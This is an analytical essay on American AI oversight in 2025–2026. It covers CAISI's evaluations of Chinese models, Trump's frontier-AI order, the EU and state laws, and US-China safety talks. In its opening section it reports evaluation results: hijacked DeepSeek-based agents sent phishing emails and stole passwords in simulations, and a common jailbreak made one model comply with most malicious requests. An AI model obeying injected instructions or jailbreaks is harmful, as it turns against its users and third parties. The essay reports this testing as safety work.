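CAISI's work on Chinese models began with DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, researchers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. They reported five main results:

- **Ability.** The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
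- **Cost.** One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- **Hijacking.** Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
- **Jailbreaking.** With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
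- **Propaganda.** DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The tests for hijacking and jailbreaking are ordinary safety work that would help a company in Norway choose a model. The propaganda test was narrower, because it looked for only one government's narratives. Lutnick presented the whole study as a contest, calling it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" which showed that "American AI dominates".

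A later study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), concentrated on ability and cost and reported no tests of safeguards. Its main result was a measure of how far China was behind. The researchers borrowed a method from school examinations, in which students' answers reveal both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are AI models:

probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(model's ability − task's difficulty))

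The researchers fitted this formula to the results and put the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

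DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated an eight-month lag. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, which makes its estimate more believable. But a single score doesn't show how results varied by subject. DeepSeek V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and trailed it on hacking, 32 percent to 46 percent.

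An official worried about a race would want to know the lag in months, but the figure also has some value for safety. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so the lag gives a rough idea of how long after an ability appears at the American frontier anyone, including criminals, can download a model that has it.

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company planned to publish its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulation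 had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder. This testing is close to what a pure safety body would do, because a freely available model that can break into small, poorly defended networks is dangerous whoever built it.

CAISI also published studies of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking and of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These reports use American models mainly as the standard of comparison. CAISI still tests American models under voluntary agreements, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so that testers can see what the models can do. NIST (2026) describes even these agreements as helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

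CAISI, which has no export-control mission, also moved towards the rivalry frame. It did so in mid-2025, while the administration was easing the H20 controls in trade talks with China, so BIS's influence does not easily explain the change. CAISI carried out the DeepSeek study on instructions in President Trump's AI Action Plan. The comparison is weakened by Lutnick's being in charge of both BIS and NIST, which houses CAISI. The comparison can show that BIS was not necessary for the change, but not that a body outside the Commerce Department would have resisted it.

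Some members of Congress pushed in the same direction. In a June 2026 letter, senators defended the centre partly because it had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). H.R. 8516, a House bill, would make the centre permanent "to ensure continued United States leadership" in AI research and evaluation, including safety evaluation (Bill Sponsor).

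### A centre that the White House could redirect

CAISI has far less money than BIS, which receives $235 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year $10 million loan, for a total of about $15 million a year.

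Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 officials hired a director and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information, Lutnick had by then invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

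Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that working closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. The end of publication is a loss because CAISI had published some unwelcome results, such as the finding that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

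Defenders of BIS can cite this history. BIS works under a permanent statute, with interagency review of its licences, whereas Lutnick could change the AI institute's purpose by issuing a statement.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the main jobs in frontier-AI oversight to three departments: the Treasury, the Defense Department (which Trump calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had 60 days to design a system for assessing frontier models. According to the Center for American Progress, the process that led to the order began with Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities.

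Suppose our laboratory in Texas had built a model that was very good at hacking.

1. **Designation.** The laboratory could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide, using classified tests of hacking ability and after consulting CISA and White House officials.
2. **Early access.** If the model was covered, the laboratory could let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to any other trusted partner.
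3. **Trusted partners.** The laboratory and the government would choose together which organisations got the model early, so that they could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
4. **Release.** The laboratory would decide when to release the model to everyone. Trump expressly ruled out reading this part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing.

Every step in Trump's executive order is voluntary. He gave BIS no role and did not mention it. Commerce had only a right to be consulted, through NIST. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. The signed order also cut the government's access from 90 days in the May draft to 30, while some in industry had wanted 14.

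CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* suggests that the Treasury was chosen to run a clearing house for software flaws because banks are important and Secretary Bessent had been dealing actively with AI companies. It notes that much of the government's cyber expertise was in agencies that the Treasury was only required to consult.

Moving the work away from BIS did not reframe it as a matter of safety. Trump wrote of "global AI dominance" and of protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries, though he did not name China. He also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which covers American criminals as well as foreign ones. But the range of dangers covered narrowed. In 2024 BIS proposed asking about biological weapons and models that copy themselves, while the NSA's tests measure only hacking. Insurance Journal's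 *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order contains no specifics on safety testing, and that Commerce already had its voluntary programme, which had grown to include Google, Microsoft and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The order is better designed than earlier federal rules in one respect, because it depends on what a model can do rather than on the compute used to train it. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a capability benchmark is a stronger basis than Biden's order, and that a mandatory system could later be built on it.

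Outsiders cannot check the benchmark because it is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and published NIST criteria for choosing trusted partners. The framework that followed in August is also secret. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only selected companies would know its details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covered.

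Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used export law against Anthropic, and the voluntary system began to look less voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order had in practice set up an involuntary system of approval before release. The liberal Center for American Progress agrees, and cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. If they are right, the threat of another export order keeps BIS important to a system that Trump left it out of.

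### The EU AI Office

The European Union gave frontier models to its AI Office, a part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The office enforces the section of the 2024 AI Act on general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A cluster exactly at the size limit in the BIS proposal, running at full speed, would pass the EU threshold in

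10²⁵ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours.

The developer can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing that risk if it seems equally capable. Compute therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission bears the burden of proof. The Act defines systemic risk by the scale of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and the definition does not depend on any rival state.

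A developer above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail and calls for developers to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

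These duties apply to anyone who offers such a model in the EU, so DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have the same obligations as OpenAI once their models pass the threshold. Developers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but only if their models pose no systemic risk. BIS had exempted open models from its 2025 controls on weights, however capable they were.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how firmly it will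 use them.

The AI Office regulates products rather than exports, so it could have ordered Anthropic to repair Fable 5 for everyone in Europe, regardless of nationality.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold from Biden's order. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties:

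- They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.
- Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments.
- They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only inside the company, normally every three months.
- They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

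California law defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This could happen if, for example, a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or evades the control of its developer or user. The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 but never finished covered most of these concerns. The law also protects employees who report dangers, a measure similar to the confidential channel that the Future of Life Institute had asked BIS to create.

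The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. It has no history of competing with China and no special knowledge of AI. The state Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then revised it to follow California's law closely. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If agencies do tend to handle new tasks the way they handled old ones, the new office may come to treat AI laboratories like banks, with regular examinations and a lot of paperwork.

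Neither state law is secure, because in December 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

### How the bodies compare with BIS

| | What triggers it | Information required | Stated purpose | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BIS proposal, 2024** (never in force) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Training plans, security of weights, test results, safety and reliability | National defence and a competitive defence industry | Compulsory answers, but no power over releases |
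| **CAISI since 2025** | A company volunteers, or CAISI picks a public model | Access to the model, if the company agrees | National security, innovation and American leadership | None |
| **June 2026 order** | The NSA finds advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days' access, if the company agrees | Cyber defence and American dominance in AI | None in the order |
| **EU AI Office** | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Tests, risk assessments, security measures, serious incidents | Health, safety, rights and the single market | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
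| **California** | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Safety plan, model reports, internal-use risks, incidents | Preventing catastrophic harm and informing the public | Penalties up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York** (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, with incidents in 72 hours | Much as in California | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |

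BIS proposed to ask for much the same information as the EU and California now require, but it explained the questions by referring to defence suppliers. The language of leadership or dominance also appears in the two federal arrangements that do not involve BIS, so changing the agency did not remove it.

Europe and the states are a poor control group for the claim about China, though. They cannot license exports of American chips, so they never had to decide whether a laboratory in Shanghai should get them. California's officials might have paid much more attention to China if they had had that power. Europe also has fewer leading laboratories to protect, so it has less to lose from strict rules. And legislators wrote these laws to deal with harm from AI, whereas federal officials were adapting powers Congress had created for other purposes. A safety law passed by Congress and enforced by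 BIS might have looked much more like California's.

### Proposals for a new American body

Most of the proposals in Congress would build on CAISI. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill (House Science Committee, 2026) provides for a study of whether the centre should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department and what further authority it needs. As a separate agency, it would be on the same level as BIS, under the same secretary.

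Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a much wider bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated the same day as Trump's order, covers the governance of frontier AI in its first part. It would also override some state laws, so Congress could weaken California's arrangements while strengthening the federal centre. Transformer reports discussion of bigger changes too, such as a budget several times larger, taking CAISI out of NIST, or moving it to another department.

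Another approach starts with legal powers rather than the choice of agency. The Center for American Progress wants a law allowing temporary restrictions on models, and suggests that Congress might also be able to override those restrictions. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of such a law. The law could make the choice of agency less important, because whichever agency held the powers could lawfully act on safety without pretending that the danger was foreign.

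The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems that show listed warning signs, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A department with that mandate would have to look at American laboratories first, since they lead the field. But a body devoted to one technology can grow attached to it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Congress has not passed it, and Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

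## Export controls and safety talks with China

No American agency can inspect a laboratory in Shanghai, however well Congress designs it. If a Chinese model started attacking hospital networks, American officials would depend on Chinese officials to warn them, and vice versa. Critics say the chip controls have damaged the trust such warnings require. A 2025 essay in The Cairo Review argued that American policy had blocked an international safety regime and would continue to, because global rules cannot work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies.

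### What the two governments agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi first agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Xi complained that American export controls harmed China's legitimate interests, but accepted the talks.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. Tarun Chhabra, who had explained in 2022 how the White House chose which technologies to control, led the American side with a State Department colleague. Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no action, and the Biden administration never held a second round. Carnegie Endowment (2026), which favours official talks, still called scepticism about them appropriate.

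The leaders got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by doing so, since neither was known to want anything else, and neither can check that the other complies. Xi also complained about the export controls, telling Biden that "small yard, high fence" was not how a major country should behave.

The United States and China held no separate talks on AI in 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, China signed the declaration on AI and the United States refused. Chinese organisations also presented a network there that Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. When Xi met President Trump in Busan in October, he listed AI as an area where the two countries could cooperate, but the negotiators spent their time on tariffs,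 rare earths and export controls.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home he said that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's H200 chip and "standard guardrails" for AI, but they signed nothing (The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said that chip controls did not come up, so either the two accounts conflict or Greer did not count talk of chips that China could already buy. Beijing kept pressing for advanced technology, and none of the announced outcomes dealt with chip controls (The Online Citizen's *Trump meets Xi in Beijing summit heavy on symbolism* (2026)). On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks about AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue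 After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced the talks.

The talks then became part of trade diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September (Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)), and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussion as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. At the White House four days later, Xi said the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). This was probably a mild reference to the chip controls. He also called for humans to keep control of AI, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology (The Business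 Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue, with its next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). American officials had announced plans for the reporting channel before the leaders met, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)). In November Bessent said the dialogue would also cover sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

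Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule on remote access to chips took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), Bessent said on television the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024, but it rests on one official's description, and his phrase "major military actions" is very vague. Bessent added that competition would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

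The Cairo Review essay went too far in saying that American policy would prevent progress. But none of these agreements limits what anyone may train, requires testing before release, or lets one side inspect the other.

### Whether export controls count as AI safety

The controls might still make agreements shallower by reducing trust in Americans among the people they negotiate with. Zilan Qian makes a similar argument in the post "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". Qian describes American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals, or assumed that Chinese nationals would support it. Qian uses the phrase "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their situation. A Chinese researcher who hears that keeping chips from China makes everyone safer may conclude that "safety" is a polite word for American advantage,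 and then listen less carefully when Americans raise dangers that both countries share.

The reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, accepts that this happens and blames a gap in the Americans' reasoning. The Americans reason that everybody wants to avoid a catastrophe, that the spread of powerful AI makes one more likely, and that export controls slow the spread, so everybody should support the controls. This leaves out who keeps the chips. People can agree that only a few actors should control the most powerful AI and still disagree about which ones. On this view, the controls reduce risk but also create winners and losers, and Americans should not expect the losers to help.

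The reply also argues that controls and cooperation are compatible. The American government and the think tank RAND work on controls, while organisations such as METR and Concordia lead contacts with China, so Chinese researchers who distrust the first group can still work with the second. It adds that Chinese companies have their own reasons to be careful. China's rules partly support this. Developers must document their training data, pass tests covering 31 listed risks and file emergency plans before they can register a generative model, according to Lawfare. But these tests concern the content a model produces, so they are weak evidence of care about catastrophic accidents.

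The reply ranks controls combined with cooperation first, controls alone second and cooperation alone last. It draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where governments can stop the spread of bombs and still work together on reactor safety. The comparison leaves out that most countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for promises about peaceful technology and disarmament, while China has made no such agreement about chips.

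The two posts agree more than their titles suggest. The reply finds no clear safety reason to hold back Chinese frontier models at present, and would let Chinese companies rent American computing power if their use were monitored for dangerous work. BIS did nearly the opposite in November 2026, when it restricted rentals at data centres abroad.

Qian's claim is about trust and the reply's is mainly about risk, so both could be right. Neither offers more than anecdotes about how much the controls have reduced trust. One unofficial dialogue on AI and national security has continued for seven years, through every round of controls, according to one of its participants in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), so the loss of trust has not ended contact. But the reply relies on a separation between controls and talks, and some of the same officials have worked on both. Chhabra helped shape the controls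 and then led the talks in Geneva. Bessent pressed to blacklist Megaspeed and was also the main American voice on the AI dialogue.

### A lead as leverage for a mutual pause

Some supporters of the controls think the controls will eventually help safety talks. Both governments might come to fear the next generation of models and want to pause training until they understand it better, but neither would pause if the other could then overtake it. A country with a lead could pause without being overtaken for about as long as the lead lasts, which would be eight months by CAISI's 2026 estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models. It could also offer to sell chips in return for limits that both sides can verify, or threaten tighter controls if the other side refuses.

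Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a broader version in a 2024 essay. He wanted democracies to isolate their worst adversaries until those countries were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The Cairo Review predicts a "rude awakening" for anyone who expects Beijing to accept that bargain. It also warns that China might move against Taiwan, where factories make the most advanced chips, if it thought American companies were about to pull decisively ahead.

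Some evidence suggests that an American lead in AI makes China more willing to negotiate. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor writes that Beijing worries about American firms building powerful hacking tools, denying them to China and leaving Chinese networks exposed. This gives Beijing a reason to support agreed practices on misuse and crisis communication. But the worry stems from a lead in models, which may owe as much to American talent and money as to export controls. The contributor also expects China to keep speeding up its work on its own AI agents.

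A government that is behind also has a good reason to reject a pause, which would keep it behind. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly once an international system of control was in place. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. This is only one precedent, but it suggests that a large lead may help a country pause alone while making it harder to get others to join.

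The leverage that chips gave Washington may also be shrinking. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have weakened it, and that frequent policy changes have left allies unsure what to follow. In November Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200. Offering chips that China does not want would gain Washington little, although Bessent also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

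American officials have not tried to trade looser chip controls for Chinese cooperation on AI safety. The H20 deal of 2025, which was about rare earths, shows that Beijing will make concessions for looser controls and that safety had to compete with other things Washington wanted.

The objection about hostility comes from *alesziegler's quick takes*, on an effective altruism forum, which says the main harm of the controls is that they are "poisoning the atmosphere for international cooperation" on AI and other matters. alesziegler also quotes an opponent who thinks controls look good in "Plan B/C worlds", labels that people in this debate generally use for futures without a strong international agreement, in which one government or company must use its own lead to work on safety. The disagreement depends on how likely an agreement is. People who think one is hopeless have little to lose by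 angering Beijing to gain time, but those who think one is possible have more at stake and should want to know whether the controls really make it less likely.

### What "safety" means in three sets of documents

Cooperation might also fail because the two governments mean different things by it. Guo and Zhang (2026) tested this in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, using official texts from the European Union, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025. They included the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

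They slid a window 15 terms wide through each set of texts and counted how often pairs of terms fell inside it together. Then they scored each pair:

score = log₂[P(both) ÷ (P(first) × P(second))] ÷ −log₂ P(both)

Here P(both) is the share of windows that contain both terms. A score of zero means the two appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of one means they always appear together. These were the closest neighbours of "safety" or, in Chinese, of *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

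| Texts | Closest terms, with scores |
|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32), trustworthy AI (0.27) |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34), risk mitigation and auditor (0.23 each) |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23), rights and interests (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to make reliable, and Chinese officials as infrastructure to keep stable. They think these differences can cause coordination to fail even when everyone sincerely wants it.

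The American result is much weaker than it looks. "Safety" appears in 280 windows out of about 2,010, a total that the published scores imply, while "robustness" appears in 15 and both appear together in 14. Chance would put them together in about two windows, so they meet 6.7 times as often as expected:

log₂ 6.7 ÷ −log₂(14 ÷ 2,010) = 2.74 ÷ 7.17 = 0.38

But a 15-term window that moves one term at a time counts a single mention 15 times, so "robustness" and "reliability" each seem to occur only once in the American texts. The claim that Americans understand safety as an engineering property rests mainly on a few terms in one or two passages. "Stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts, which is more but still few. The European link with health is much better supported, since "health" occurs 83 times.

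Even with more text, this method could not show that different meanings caused poor cooperation. Guo and Zhang did not measure cooperation, and they acknowledge that officials may not act as their documents suggest. None of their leading American terms concern chips, exports or China, so the study cannot test the effect of BIS. The incident channel of September 2026 shows that two governments can agree on something useful without sharing a definition. The study does add to Qian's point. If an American tells a Chinese official that export controls are "AI safety", the interpreter will probably use the same word for "safety" as for "security", which makes the claim sound even more like a defence of American power.

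### The controls or the wider relationship

On three occasions after BIS tightened the export controls, Chinese officials did not pull back from work on AI risk, which suggests that the controls themselves did not harm the safety talks.

| American move | Chinese retaliation | Next Chinese step on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| BIS tightens the chip rule, October 2023 | Licences for graphite exports, three days later | Signs a declaration at Britain's AI safety summit after two weeks, and accepts talks with Biden after four |
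| BIS adds 140 names to the Entity List, December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, the next day | Presents its network of safety organisations in Paris after ten weeks |
| BIS issues the affiliates rule, September 2025 | Broad controls on rare earths, ten days later | Xi names AI as a field for cooperation after a month |

Beijing retaliated by restricting mineral exports, where it could do the most harm, and left the AI talks alone. According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, the trade scholar Cui Fan begins an account of the 2025 dispute with the American rule of 29 September. Many in Washington, however, thought China's response was disproportionate. The controls clearly made the relationship worse, but the visible damage was to trade.

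Three cases are limited evidence, and Chinese officials might have offered more without the controls. The complaints in Geneva took up part of a meeting that produced nothing. BIS loosened its policy on the H200 at the start of 2026, the busiest year of talks, as one would expect if controls were the obstacle. But that year also brought a trade truce, three meetings between the leaders by November, and AI models whose hacking abilities worried both governments, any of which might help explain the talks.

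When Beijing has broken off talks with Washington, the reason has usually been Taiwan. In August 2022, two months before the first chip rule, it suspended climate talks and several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. These decisions are the best evidence that wider hostility matters more than chip controls.

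There was hostility in Washington too. Helen Toner, an expert on Chinese AI policy, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that "China bad" was one of the few things American politicians could agree on, so a policy that hurt China could win support even if it had no clear goal. If so, the controls partly resulted from the bad relationship, which they then made worse.

American officials would also have been cautious even without export controls. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing safety techniques could help Chinese developers "drive faster and more dangerously". It notes that the United States decided not to give Pakistan American electronic locks for its nuclear weapons, partly because officials feared that Pakistan would then keep the weapons at higher readiness. In 2025 and 2026, some of the reluctance to limit AI came from the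 Trump administration, which was not reacting to anything China had said about chips.

### The same controls from another agency

There is little sign that Beijing cares which American agency issues a restriction. On 28 October 2024 the Treasury, not BIS, issued a rule limiting American investment in Chinese chips and AI. China's Foreign Ministry protested and promised to defend the country's interests, much as it does when BIS acts. Nineteen days later Xi joined Biden in the statement on nuclear weapons. The Treasury and the National Security Council also wrote the remote-access rule of November 2026, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead the same week. In Geneva the Chinese delegation complained to White House and State Department officials about American policy as a whole.

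Chinese commentators who worry about cooperation tend to blame the general attitude of rivalry. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* to the language of "winning the AI race". American politicians would have used that language whichever agency ran the controls.

Beijing might have reacted worse if a safety agency had issued the same rules. Qian argues that Americans lose trust when they present an advantage over China as a benefit to everyone. An AI Safety Institute that refused chips to Shanghai would have done this whenever it announced the controls. With BIS in charge, the controls were at least presented honestly. CAISI has since undone some of that benefit by publishing comparisons that treat Chinese models as an adversary's.

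A safety agency with power over American laboratories could have imposed limits at home first and then asked China to match them. Chinese officials might still have refused, especially while China could not buy the best chips, but they would have had a harder time dismissing the request as an attempt to keep China behind.

The choice of agency also affects who can do the work once talks begin. Bessent has promised to exchange testing methods with China. CAISI, not BIS, employs the federal officials who know most about testing frontier models for dangers other than hacking.
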